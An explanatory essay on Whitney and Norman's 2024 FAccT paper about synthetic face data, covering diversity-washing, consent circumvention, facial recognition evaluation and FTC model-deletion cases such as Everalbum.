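# "Real Risks of Fake Data": Whitney and Norman on synthetic data, diversity-washing and consent

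## What the paper argues and what kinds of synthetic data it covers

*Real Risks of Fake Data*, by Cedric Deslandes Whitney and Justin Norman, is about synthetic data, which people make to resemble real records or images and use in their place. Whitney and Norman, both then at the University of California, Berkeley, published the paper in June 2024 at FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. It won a Best Paper Award, according to ACM FAccT's *List of accepted papers*.

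Whitney and Norman argue that a developer who adds artificial faces to a dataset can make it look representative while missing how people really differ. They call this diversity-washing. They also argue that artificial faces let a developer avoid or hide the question of whether people agreed to the use of their pictures, which they call consent circumvention. Consent matters in the United States because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, has relied on the lack of it when making companies delete models. Both arguments apply beyond faces, but most of the examples come from facial recognition.

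Each author contributed half of the material. The paper discusses face datasets that Norman built for an earlier study with Shruti Agarwal of Adobe and Hany Farid of Berkeley. That study, *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023), tested two popular recognition systems on the kind of poor image that police often have. The legal half draws on "one author's experience at the FTC". The paper doesn't name that author, but it is almost certainly Whitney, whose biography at IAPP, the privacy professionals' association (*Cedric Whitney*), includes a graduate internship at the agency. Norman was previously in the Marine Corps and at Cisco, Fitbit, Cloudera and Yelp, according to TWIML AI's *Justin Norman*.

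### How facial recognition works, and why developers make faces

Facial recognition software matches a picture of a face to an identity. To build it, developers collect photographs, usually many per person, and label each one with the person it shows. They then train a neural network to turn each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. Norman and colleagues tested two such systems, FaceNet, which uses 128 numbers, and ArcFace, which uses 512. Training adjusts the network until embeddings are close together for pictures of the same person and far apart for pictures of different people. The software can then compare two faces that were not in the training photographs by measuring how close their embeddings are, and it treats a close pair as a match. The people in the training photographs may be different from the people the system is later used on.

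Testing requires labelled pictures too. Precision is the share of pictures returned by a search that show the right person, and recall is the share of that person's pictures in the database that the search finds. If the database has ten pictures of a woman and a search for her returns eight pictures, six of them correct, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. Norman and colleagues would tolerate lower precision at the start of an investigation, when detectives can check each lead, but would demand high precision from evidence in a criminal trial. They also point out that the score depends on who else is in the database, since a man who looks like nobody else there is easy to find. A fair test therefore requires control over the comparison faces, which is limited with photographs scraped from the web.

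Developers generate synthetic faces partly for control and partly because good real datasets are scarce. Hardly any real dataset is large, varied, accurately labelled and made with the consent of the people in it. Whitney and Norman describe the large open ones as very basic (well-lit passport photographs, for instance), too narrow in race, gender or pose, or flawed in some other way. Researchers built many of the biggest by copying pictures from the web without consent, and a good number of those have since disappeared. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 real datasets for training facial recognition. The original distributors still offered three, another three had never been public, and the other ten were no longer available from their source, although copies often circulate online. One of the ten is CASIA-WebFace, which holds about half a million pictures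 of celebrities. Norman used it in the evaluation that the 2024 paper revisits.

Photographs collected with consent exist in small numbers. Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) announced one such collection, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, which Sony AI built to find bias in computer vision. It contains 10,318 images of more than 1,900 people, according to Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing*. CASIA-WebFace has about fifty times as many images, and the largest scraped set has 260 million.

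Synthetic faces have become good enough to train on. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that systems trained on the two best synthetic datasets, VariFace and VIGFace, reached 95.67% and 94.91% accuracy on standard benchmarks, compared with 94.70% for CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of real faces. Neither synthetic dataset is public, and the best one that anyone can download, Vec2Face, reached 93.52%. CASIA-WebFace dates from 2014 and is a modest standard of comparison, so these figures do not show that synthetic faces match the largest real collections. They do explain why a developer with no lawful source of half a million photographs would find synthetic faces attractive.

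### Three kinds of synthetic data

Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues (2022) noted in *Synthetic Data*, a report that the Royal Society commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute, that the term has no widely accepted definition. They proposed a broad one, covering data generated by a purpose-built mathematical model or algorithm to serve some data science task. Whitney and Norman define synthetic data as data that someone makes in order to use it as if it were real, and in which no item has a one-to-one counterpart in the world. A synthetic image of a face, for example, can pass for a photograph but does not show an actual person. They include three kinds of data, which differ in how much they depend on data from real people.

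Augmented data is real data that someone has altered. For example, a developer may blur a photograph of an actor, darken it or lower its resolution, perhaps to imitate a security camera, and may make dozens of versions of the same picture. Every version is still a photograph of that actor, so augmented data doesn't fit the definition of synthetic data well, and Whitney and Norman admit that the category is "fuzzier" than the others. They include it because, like the output of a generative model, it derives from a real dataset and carries over that dataset's flaws.

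Generated data is the output of a generative model, a system that learns patterns from real examples and produces new examples. For faces, developers mostly use two designs. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained together. One makes images, the other tries to distinguish them from real photographs, and the first improves until its images are hard to tell from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image emerges, a process it learns from real images to which noise has been added. A developer could use either design to generate fifty pictures each of ten thousand people who do not exist. The images need not match any real person, but the model learns to make them from photographs of real people.

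Generators sometimes reproduce particular training images as well as general patterns. In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Shahreza and Marcel (2024) exhaustively searched six synthetic face datasets, some made with GANs and some with diffusion models, for images that too closely resembled the generator's training photographs. They found several in every dataset, and in some cases the generator appeared to have memorised a person. Researchers call this identity leakage. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026) gives a working test, under which a generated face leaks if recognition software scores it as the same identity as a real face in the training data. The 2024 examples prove that leakage happens, but a handful of cases per dataset cannot establish how often.

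Procedurally created data comes from components that a designer puts together. Whitney and Norman compare it to making a video game character, where the player starts with a basic head and picks its features. Professional software starts with a three-dimensional model of a head, stretches skin over it, adds hair, glasses and clothing, sets the lighting and renders an image. The basic heads come from scans of real people's faces, but the finished image is far removed from any person who was scanned.

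Norman's position on that distance seems to have changed. In 2023 Norman and colleagues wrote that this graphics method avoids the privacy concerns of generative models, which rely on images of real people. A year later Whitney and Norman called procedurally created faces derivative too, because someone's body was scanned to make them. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since a face can be impossible to trace to anyone and still be based on a person whom nobody properly asked for consent.

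In practice, these kinds of synthetic data overlap. Norman's synthetic faces came from Synthesis AI, a company whose software combines classic rendering with generative synthesis, and the 2024 paper classes them as procedurally created. Generative methods are much more common. Of the 25 synthetic face datasets that Borsukiewicz and colleagues reviewed, 21 came from GANs or diffusion models, two from 3D models alone, and two from a 3D model followed by a diffusion model. Cost may be part of the reason, since the review cites an estimate of $7,200 for rendering 100,000 images. So when a developer describes a training set as synthetic faces, it was very probably produced using photographs of real people at some stage.

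### Utility, fidelity and privacy

Whitney and Norman judge synthetic data by three properties they take from Jordon and colleagues. Utility is how useful the data is for a given task. A common way to measure it is to train one model on synthetic data and another on real data, then test both on real data. Fidelity is how closely the synthetic data matches the real data in a direct comparison, for example of the share of each age group or how two features vary together. Privacy depends on how much the synthetic data reveals about the real data it came from.

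Privacy, utility and fidelity conflict with one another. Blurring a photograph until nobody could recognise the person protects her privacy well, but it removes exactly what a recognition system has to learn, so the picture loses most of its utility for training one. It also loses fidelity as a likeness of her face. Sharpening the picture reverses these effects. Much depends on the task, since the same blurred image might work well for software that only counts the people in a room. Whitney and Norman chose facial recognition because it is the hard case, where the system has to learn the very identity that needs protecting.

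Jordon and colleagues warn that synthetic data is not automatically private and that, as a rule of thumb, privacy falls as fidelity rises. For example, if a dataset about wealth includes a multi-billionaire, the synthetic version either gets the figures for the very rich wrong or reveals something about that one person. An artificial face can be perfectly sharp and still show nobody, but the same trade-off would arise for a face with rare features in a small group.

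Part of the conflict is mathematical. Differential privacy is a formal guarantee that the output of a procedure hardly changes when one person's record is added or removed. Jordon and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient algorithm can both give this guarantee and preserve the correlations between every pair of features for all possible datasets. An efficient algorithm does exist if it only has to preserve most of the correlations, but the user then has to find out which ones were lost. The practical advice is therefore to make synthetic data for a stated purpose and preserve what that purpose needs. A pure simulation uses no real data, so privacy is complete, but the simulated data can contain only what the designer thought to include, which makes conclusions about the real world unreliable.

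Whitney and Norman are a little stricter than their source here. They present the three properties as conditions that synthetic data must meet to stand in for real data. Jordon and colleagues treat the properties more as quantities to trade off, and deny that synthetic data can replace real data.

### Who is in the data, and who lives with the result

Two further terms come from *The Subjects and Stages of AI Dataset Development* (Khan and Hanna, 2022), a legal article on how people build datasets. The data subject is the person whose information is in the dataset, and the model subject is the person affected by the decisions of a model trained on it. An actor whose picture ended up in CASIA-WebFace is a data subject. A shopper whom a store's cameras wrongly flag as a thief is a model subject, even if no training set contains their picture. One person can be both. The framework also includes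 the curator who assembles the dataset, the annotator who labels it and the copyright holder.

The data subject in an ordinary photograph can in principle be identified. Synthetic data blurs that role or seems to abolish it, while the model subject is as exposed as before. Of the paper's two claims, diversity-washing mainly concerns model subjects, who may face a system that nobody properly checked on people like them. Consent circumvention begins with data subjects, who lose their say over how their faces are used.

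### What kind of evidence the paper offers

Whitney and Norman base their argument on a case study and a reading of FTC enforcement cases, not on interviews, a survey or a new experiment. The paper's ethics statement says that the work had no study participants and neither created nor deployed new technology. The case study describes what went wrong, or could have, with face datasets Norman had made, and briefly discusses a similar dataset from Microsoft. Whitney and Norman say they are not presenting it as new work on evaluating facial recognition. They used only public information about the FTC cases, not what Whitney had learned at the agency. They say they hoped to provide a starting point for understanding how synthetic data can go wrong. Their material suits that aim because it can show in detail how a problem arises, but it doesn't measure how many developers have run into it.

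The case study also concerns testing a facial recognition system rather than training one. Norman and colleagues stressed that others had used synthetic faces to train recognition systems, while they were using theirs to evaluate existing systems. The 2024 paper often discusses training and evaluation together, but the consequences differ. A system trained on data that lacks some group of people tends to work badly for them. If the test data has the same gap, the system's score is misleading, and a police force could buy the software in the belief that someone had checked it on everyone. Jordon and colleagues had already recommended that any tool meant for the real world should have its final evaluation on real data. Norman's evaluation used real faces from CASIA-WebFace alongside the artificial ones.

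## Diversity-washing: when a dataset only looks representative

Whitney and Norman define diversity-washing as a superficial answer to valid criticism of who is in a dataset. Suppose critics complain that 90% of the faces in a company's dataset are white. The company generates Black, Asian and Arab faces until the groups are equal in size, then announces that the dataset is balanced. If the new faces are poor likenesses of real people in those groups, a system trained on them may still work badly for those people, but critics can no longer cite the 90% figure as evidence of a problem.

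The argument has four steps:

1. Someone fairly criticises a dataset for under-representing a group.
2. The developer adds synthetic faces until the group's numbers look right.
3. The added faces lack variation that matters, either because it is cultural and the designers missed it or because the faces derive from too few real people.
4. Buyers, courts and the public take the numbers as proof that the problem is solved.

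Software can correct the number of faces from each group, so the diversity-washing argument depends mostly on whether the added faces lack variation that matters. Whitney and Norman distinguish statistical diversity, which is roughly having the right number of people in each group, from representational diversity, which means capturing how those people really vary. They argue that much of this variation follows from cultural practices that are hard to reduce to numbers. For example, a developer could put headscarves on the correct share of synthetic women but drape every scarf the same way. That could affect a recognition system, since a scarf may hide the hairline, ears or chin. Other customs may have no effect, and Whitney and Norman do not measure which ones do.

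Whitney and Norman also give little direct evidence that audiences are fooled. They argue, plausibly, that police officers, judges and members of Congress are poorly equipped to check a vendor's accuracy figures, but they don't document anyone being misled by synthetic faces. The FTC did later accuse a software company, IntelliVision, of overstating how many faces it had trained its software on.

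### Whether it has to be deliberate

Words like "greenwashing" usually suggest an intent to deceive. Whitney and Norman's definition doesn't mention intent, and their main example was an accident that happened to Norman, so by their definition a developer can diversity-wash by mistake. This makes sense from the point of view of someone the system misidentifies, who is no better off if the developer was sincere. The drawback is that the term sounds like an accusation but covers both carelessness and fraud.

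Diversity-washing differs from sampling bias, which occurs when a dataset's makers collect data from an unrepresentative group of people. If a dataset is 90% white and its makers say so, it is biased but not diversity-washed, because nobody has pretended to fix the bias. Diversity-washing also differs from participation-washing, a term critics use for consulting affected people without giving them any real power, because a developer can diversity-wash a dataset without consulting anyone.

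Whitney and Norman do not claim to have coined the term "diversity-washing". Others seem to have used it earlier for companies whose hiring is less diverse than their public statements suggest.

### The lineup test

The accident happened while Norman was preparing the 2023 evaluation of facial recognition. The finished synthetic dataset had 200,000 images of 8,000 artificial people. Norman and colleagues took a picture of one person, the probe, and placed a different picture of the same person in a lineup with five decoys, the people whose embeddings were most similar. The system passed if it scored the right person closer to the probe than any decoy, so guessing would succeed one time in six. They ran the same test on real faces from CASIA-WebFace.

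| System | Accuracy on real faces | Accuracy on synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 73.1% | 75.5% |
| ArcFace | 82.7% | 95.6% |

FaceNet's two scores are close, but ArcFace did much better on synthetic faces than on real ones. Norman and colleagues suggest that ArcFace is suited to clean pictures because its developers removed noisy images from its training data. Details of the real-face test may also have contributed. *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (Norman and Farid, 2025) reports a rerun of that test on a larger set of real photographs. ArcFace's accuracy rose to 89.5%, which would close about half of the gap.

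Norman and colleagues also degraded the probe pictures, for example by blurring them or adding noise, and found that accuracy on real and synthetic faces could fall at quite different rates. They corrected for this with a lookup table. If a little blur reduced accuracy on real faces to 70%, and synthetic faces needed more blur to reach the same accuracy, the table paired those two levels of blur. After this calibration, the synthetic results closely matched the real ones, and they concluded that the synthetic faces were a reasonable proxy.

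The calibration matched overall accuracy, which can hide large differences between groups. If a system is 90% accurate on real white faces and 60% accurate on real Black faces, with equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 75%. A synthetic dataset on which it scores 75% for both groups would match that figure and hide the 30-point gap. Norman and colleagues reported accuracy by race only for the synthetic faces, so their results cannot show whether the match held within each group.

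### What 208 faces can show

On synthetic faces, FaceNet was 81.0% accurate for 1,659 white people, 76.0% for 208 Black people and 74.1% for 5,633 people of all other ethnicities. The three groups total 7,500 people, not 8,000, and the paper does not explain the difference. ArcFace's accuracies for the three groups were within about one percentage point of each other. Norman and colleagues described the FaceNet result as a small but real racial bias.

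They gave no margin of error, but a rough calculation, which is not theirs, is easy to do. Treating each person as one independent trial, the standard error of the difference between white and Black accuracy is

√(0.81 × 0.19 / 1,659 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 208) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 5-point gap therefore runs from about −1 to 11 points. The true gap could be zero, or twice what they measured. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the small Black group. With 1,659 Black faces as well, the standard error would have been about 1.4 points and the same gap would have been convincing. The gap between white people and the large "other" group is well beyond chance, but that category mixes so many populations that it's hard to know whom the result is about.

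A small group can also distort the test. FaceNet's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 94.9% when Norman and colleagues used less similar decoys. With only 208 Black faces to draw on, the closest five matches for a Black probe were probably less similar than they would have been in a larger pool, which would make the lineup easier and hide some of the bias. If the software made its Black faces too much alike, the lineup would be harder and the bias exaggerated. More trials on the same 208 faces would not show which happened.

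### What the software returned

Synthesis AI's software lets a user choose the lighting and the age, race, gender, hair and pose of the people it generates. Whitney and Norman say that when Norman first tested it, he asked it to randomize race. The result looked diverse at a glance and had equal numbers of men and women, but most of the faces were white, and the software lacked variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women. The software did not warn the user or compare the output with census figures.

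Whitney and Norman don't explain the cause, but if most of the faces in a library are white, a random choice from it will produce mostly white faces. They give no counts for this first batch, which must have differed from the final dataset, where white people made up 22% of those whose race the 2023 paper reported and Black people still made up under 3%.

This example falls just short of diversity-washing, because Norman noticed the imbalance and a simple count was enough to reveal it. It does show how easily a user could believe that a setting marked "random" had taken care of diversity. Whitney and Norman turn to Microsoft for an example of the more worrying case, in which the counts are right but the faces are still inadequate.

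### Microsoft's 511 scans

In 2021, Microsoft released FaceSynthetics, a dataset of 100,000 procedurally created images. Whitney and Norman object that its faces derive from scans of 511 people, only 30 of whom were Black men, with even fewer people in several other groups. They argue that the software therefore generated whole racial categories in the dataset from fewer than 30 faces each.

That is not quite how it works. Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues (2021), in *Fake it till you make it*, describe a model that blends all 511 scans. It represents a face shape as the average face plus a weighted sum of typical ways in which faces differ:

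face = average + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + …

Each S is a pattern of change across the whole face, such as a wider jaw with a shorter chin, and each β controls how strongly it applies. Wood and colleagues calculated the β values for the 511 people, fitted a single multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) to them, and drew new faces from it, so a new face can combine variation from everyone scanned. But a distribution centred on the average scan will produce few faces typical of a small group, and the differences among 30 men have little effect on its shape.

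The criticism applies more strongly to skin. Wood and colleagues did not blend skin textures, because blending loses fine details such as wrinkles and pores. Instead, they gave each synthetic face one of 200 sets of textures, each taken from an individual scan. If those 200 people had the same ethnic mix as the full 511, about 12 were Black men, and every synthetic face with a Black man's texture would reuse the skin of one of them. The software also picks shape, skin and hair independently. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that this produces unusual combinations, such as feminine faces with beards. It also loses real patterns of which features occur together, and equal counts for each feature would not restore them.

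Whitney and Norman call the dataset "100,000 individuals", while Wood and colleagues counted images. The number of individuals and the number of images may be the same, since the procedure starts each face with a new random identity. But the dataset would then have only one picture per person, making it useless for training face recognition, which needs several of each. Microsoft's *DigiFace-1M*, a later dataset made for recognition, has 720,000 images of 10,000 identities in one part and 500,000 images of 100,000 identities in the other.

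Wood and colleagues used FaceSynthetics for a different purpose: to train software that finds points such as the corners of the eyes, or labels each pixel as nose, hair or skin. Thirty scans might be enough to learn where a nose is but not to learn what distinguishes one man from another. On the project's web page, Wood and colleagues say their landmark software also worked well on real photographs of people of varied ages and ethnicities. They also say that diverse output requires diverse source data, which is close to Whitney and Norman's point. Whitney and Norman could count the 30 Black men only because Microsoft had published the ethnic breakdown of its scans.

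### The case for synthetic diversity

The best argument for synthetic faces is that they allow controlled experiments. In scraped photographs, race is correlated with age, lighting, pose and camera quality. If a system does worse on Black faces, the cause might be the system itself or darker pictures of Black people in the test set. With synthetic faces, a developer can vary apparent skin tone while keeping the other factors nearly fixed. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* describes a 2023 experiment of this kind, which used 10,200 synthetic faces and 555,000 human judgements to check what the pictures showed and which ones looked like the same person.

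Datasets of real faces also represent people poorly. *SynthFaces* (Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues, 2026) found that 88% of the faces in AgeDB-30, a standard benchmark, were white, and that 75% of those in another, Labeled Faces in the Wild, were male. Collecting more photographs of minorities has drawbacks too, and Whitney and Norman warn that making vulnerable communities more visible often hurts them.

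Some synthetic datasets now work well as tests. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 recognition models on 12 synthetic and 7 real datasets. Model rankings on the two best synthetic datasets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, agreed with rankings on the real datasets about as closely as the real datasets' rankings agreed with one another. ControlFace10k tended to rank the models in reverse order, although it was designed for testing. The paper doesn't break these results down by demographic group, so a dataset could pass this check and still hide a racial gap.

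Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, explain when adding synthetic data can help. The aim is a lower error on the people the system will actually serve:

L_Q(θ_aug) < L_Q(θ_base)

Here Q is that population, L_Q is the error on it, and the two θs are the models trained with and without the synthetic data. We can expect the inequality to hold only if the generator has relevant information that the original dataset lacks. A generator trained on a dataset with 30 Black men has no information about a 31st. It may smooth the model's decisions slightly, but it tends to repeat the dataset's imbalances and can make them worse. Wyllie and colleagues studied a related problem in *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), where models train on the output of earlier models and minority groups can gradually disappear from the data.

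Outside information sometimes helps. Kulynych and colleagues describe medical research in which diagnostic software became more consistent across demographic groups when the generator also learned from unlabelled images from the hospitals where the software would be used. But they also cite a warning that attempts to fill gaps can produce "caricatures" of minorities, a problem practitioners have reported.

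### Whether synthetic faces narrow the gaps

So far, systems trained on synthetic faces have usually been less fair than systems trained on real ones. *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (2023) reports that generators roughly reproduced the diversity of their training data, and that the resulting recognition systems were more biased than one trained on real faces. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) also reports a significantly larger gap between the best and worst groups when the training data was synthetic. In its tests, accuracy was usually lowest for Asian faces. In the results Borsukiewicz and colleagues collected for their 2025 review, accuracy was usually lowest for African faces and always highest for white ones, so which group does worst evidently depends on the test.

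Balancing synthetic faces across demographic groups has not reliably made face recognition fairer. Atzori, Cosseddu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness*, combined real faces with demographically balanced synthetic ones, and fairness stayed the same or got worse in nearly all of their tests. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026), synthetic data improved average accuracy on poor images but did not consistently reduce the differences between groups.

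SynthFaces is the most encouraging recent result. Karpukhin and colleagues trained a system on 500,000 images generated in equal numbers by race, age and gender. They set its threshold so that it wrongly matched 0.1% of pairs of different people, then divided the rate at which it missed true matches in each racial group by the overall rate. Averaged over five benchmarks, the worst-off group's ratio was 1.10, compared with 1.28 and 1.53 for systems trained on two other synthetic datasets.

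This shows progress among synthetic datasets, but Karpukhin and colleagues did not compare their system with one trained on real faces. Their system was also less accurate overall, and a ratio can improve just because everyone does worse. If a system misses 4% of matches for one group and 3% overall, the ratio is 1.33. If it misses 51% and 50%, the ratio is 1.02, although the gap is still one point. Lower accuracy probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the gap in accuracy between groups also shrank on a balanced test set, to 4.3 points from 6.8 and 8.7.

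The same study measures the central idea of diversity-washing most clearly. Karpukhin and colleagues asked Flux.2, a general image generator, for 1,000 faces, first with a generic prompt and then with prompts that cycled through demographic groups. They compared both sets with faces from their own method, ID-Flow.

| Method | Distance from equal group counts (lower is better) | Distance from each face to its nearest lookalike (higher is better) |
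|---|---|---|
| Flux.2, generic prompt | 0.891 | 0.257 |
| Flux.2, balanced prompts | 0.101 | 0.201 |
| ID-Flow | 0.037 | 0.751 |

Asking for balance almost equalised the groups but made the faces more alike. Anyone who looked only at the counts would have seen a great improvement. ID-Flow did far better on both measures, though it had an advantage on similarity because that measure compares face embeddings, which ID-Flow works with directly. But its faces were still too similar for combinations of race and age that were rare in its training data, and Karpukhin and colleagues had to filter them.

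### What would support a claim of diversity

Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* that dataset makers should treat diversity as social scientists treat other abstract concepts, by defining what they mean by it, choosing a way to measure it, and checking that the measurement is reliable and captures what they meant. The evidence they need depends on the claim, since "our dataset is diverse" could mean that it has equal numbers of each race, that the faces within each race vary as much as real ones, or that systems trained on it work equally well for everyone.

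For synthetic faces, a developer could start by publishing how many real people each group's faces were based on, as Microsoft did, and how much the faces within each group vary compared with real faces. The most important evidence is the system's error rate for each group on real photographs, with margins of error. Kulynych and colleagues point out that this is awkward, because developers often turn to synthetic data when they lack real data from those groups. But testing takes much less data than training. At around 80% accuracy, about 700 independent trials per group would give a margin of error of three percentage points either way, and a developer could reasonably collect that many photographs with consent.

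## Consent circumvention: how synthetic data can weaken a legal safeguard

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the FTC does much of the work of policing how companies use people's photographs. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something that could affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove intent. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

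Whitney and Norman argue that the FTC has challenged badly sourced models mainly by alleging deception, and that synthetic data makes this approach harder to use. An app deceives its users if it promises to keep their photographs private and then sells the photographs, even if no user is harmed. A company may also act unfairly without breaking a promise, as when a shop's cameras regularly flag innocent customers as thieves.

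Some of these cases have ended in model deletion, or algorithmic disgorgement, in which a company destroys both the improperly obtained data and the models it built on that data. Deleting only the photographs would let the company keep most of what it gained, because a trained model works without them. Whitney and Norman add that losing a valuable model deters companies more than a relatively small fine. The FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, covered "any algorithms or equations" that originated from Facebook users' information, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. The clearest example in facial recognition came in 2021.

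### The Everalbum case

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people installed. In February 2017 it added a feature that grouped users' pictures by the faces in them. The feature was on by default, and at first users could not turn it off. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc*, a help page posted in July 2018 said that by turning face recognition on, "you are letting us know that it's ok" to use the embeddings of people in the user's pictures. At that time only users in Texas, Illinois, Washington and the European Union could choose whether to use face recognition. Everyone else got the choice in April 2019. About a quarter of the roughly 300,000 users who responded when asked about the feature turned it off.

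Everalbum also used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition software. Between September 2017 and August 2019, it combined millions of faces from their photographs with public datasets to make four training sets. It discarded the software it built from the first two and sent the software from the third to a government laboratory for accuracy testing. The fourth set included only those customers who had switched on face recognition. Everalbum used the resulting software in its app and in a product it sold to businesses under the name Paravision, for uses such as security and payments. It also told customers that deactivating an account would delete their pictures, but it deleted none of them until at least October 2019.

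The FTC charged Everalbum with making two false statements, one about users' control over face recognition and one about deletion. Neither charge concerned training models on users' faces, but the remedy covered those models. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to destroy the pictures from deactivated accounts and 90 days to destroy any embeddings made without users' express consent. It also gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy every model "developed in whole or in part" using the faces it had collected through Ever. The FTC made the settlement final in May 2021.

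The order covered even the fourth model, which Everalbum had trained only on users who opted in. Those users had agreed to let the app sort their albums, but the pop-up message they clicked did not mention developing a product for businesses.

### How synthetic data could get in the way

Everalbum could have used synthetic data in two ways. It could have bought a million artificial faces and left its users' pictures alone, and the FTC would then have had no broken promise about training data to cite. Or it could have trained a generator on its users' pictures, then trained Paravision's software on the generator's output. The users would have had the same grievance, but anyone inspecting the final training set would have found only artificial faces.

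Whitney and Norman argue that deception claims become weaker in both situations, which leaves the FTC to rely on unfairness. They observe that in cases up to 2024, the FTC had used deception to challenge the collection of data and unfairness to challenge the use of a finished model. Without deception, the FTC would probably act later, after a system had started to hurt people. It could legally act sooner, since a practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause injury, but likely injury is harder to prove than injury that has already happened.

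The argument's first premise, that enforcement has rested on missing consent, needs some qualification. The FTC charged Everalbum because it made untrue statements about consent and deletion. Section 5 does not require a company to get consent before it trains on a photograph, so a company that promised its users less would have been harder to charge, with or without synthetic data.

Whitney and Norman also overstate how many model deletion cases concerned deception. They list Everalbum, Amazon's Ring, Rite Aid, Kurbo and Clearview as companies that had collected data deceptively. But the FTC's case against Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children, rested on a statute that requires parents' consent, and the case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid on unfairness. Clearview, which scraped billions of faces from the web, does not belong on the list because the FTC had brought no model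 deletion case against it. Clearview's best-known American settlement, in 2022, ended a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under Illinois law.

Whitney and Norman also wrongly write that the Supreme Court had neutered the FTC's power to levy fines. The 2021 ruling, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, stopped the agency from using one section of its statute to make companies repay consumers or give up their profits. Even before the ruling, the FTC generally could not fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. If anything, the correction helps their argument, because the FTC has more need to take companies' models if it can seldom take their money.

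### Hiding the data subject, or having none

Everalbum could have used synthetic data in two ways that raise different problems, which Whitney and Norman tend to conflate. If a company trains a generator on pictures it had no right to use, the artificial faces hide a wrong it has already committed. If a company uses no personal data, or only data from people who agreed, it has wronged no data subject. The regulator still loses a way to stop a harmful model, but model subjects bear that loss.

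CASIA-WebFace, the set of scraped celebrity photographs that Norman used, belongs to the first kind. Nobody asked the celebrities for informed consent, and blurring an actor's picture or training a generator on it does not change that. Whitney and Norman cite research showing that recognition software works better on people whose faces were in its training data, so an actor may become easier to track because of a dataset he never agreed to join. This risk plainly applies to software trained on blurred copies of his photographs, but it is much less clear whether it applies to software trained on artificial faces, which resemble him only slightly or not at all.

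But deception law was already a poor fit for CASIA-WebFace. The researchers who scraped the pictures had made no promises to the people in them, so there was little for synthetic data to circumvent. A law that requires consent even without such a promise would fit better, such as Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. Whitney and Norman illustrate the act with *Vance v. IBM*, a lawsuit over a dataset of public photographs called Diversity in Faces. They say the court affirmed that IBM had violated the act, but the judge only declined to dismiss the suit, in 2020. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling did not find that IBM had broken the law.

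Suppose a company pays 500 volunteers to have their faces scanned, tells them it will use the scans to make artificial faces for training facial recognition, and does exactly that. This case belongs to the second kind, and the volunteers seem to have no grounds for complaint. If the consent form had mentioned only video games, they would have good grounds, but the artificial faces would make the misuse harder to discover. Whitney and Norman say that software like Synthesis AI's, which made Norman's synthetic faces, rests on "at best, ambiguous consent". They don't describe what the people behind that software had agreed to, so their evidence supports a general worry about face scans more than a charge against the company. Elsewhere they accept that synthetic data can be a good option when the original data was collected with proper consent.

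The example of the paid volunteers also shows that the weakening of the safeguard has little to do with synthetic data itself. A company that bought half a million real photographs with full consent would be just as safe from a charge of deceptive collection, and its software could be just as bad at recognising Black shoppers. Consent protects the people in the dataset. It has sometimes also protected the people a system is used on, but only because developers often got their data improperly. The difference is that synthetic data lets a company obtain training faces lawfully for much less than it would cost to photograph people.

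### When a generated face is still personal data

Identity leakage, in which a generator reproduces someone it learned from, matters legally as well as technically. The FTC's Everalbum order defined biometric information as data about an "identified or identifiable person", which would probably exclude an artificial face that resembles nobody but would include one that is recognisably a user's. If one generated face in 10,000 reproduced a user's, a dataset of 500,000 would contain about 50 pictures of real people.

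*Not All Similarity Is Leakage* uses recognition software to test for leakage, and its test sensibly ignores the general likeness that any two bearded men of forty might share. But whoever runs the test needs the original photographs, which the developer has and the people in them usually can't get. The result also depends on how close a match the software is set to require. Even a perfect score would show only that the output identifies nobody. The developer would still have used people's pictures to train the generator, perhaps without asking them.

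### Tracing data through altered copies

The FTC has to know which data went into a model before it can order the model's deletion. That requires a record of where the data came from and how it changed, called the data's lineage. Whitney and Norman note that many companies keep poor records even of ordinary datasets, and that synthetic data multiplies what they have to record. For example, a developer might take 1,000 photographs, make ten degraded versions of each, train a generator on the resulting 10,000 images, produce 50,000 artificial faces, and mix those with faces from a 3D modelling program. If a woman in the original photographs objects, good records would let the developer find the ten altered copies of her picture, but no record could show which of the 50,000 artificial faces her picture influenced, because the generator learned from all the images together.

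The wording of the Everalbum order avoids part of this problem. It covers any model developed even partly with users' faces, so the FTC needed to know only whether a model had used any of them and did not have to trace individual people. It would clearly cover a generator trained on those faces, and arguably a second model trained on the generator's output. None of the cases that Whitney and Norman cite tested that reading.

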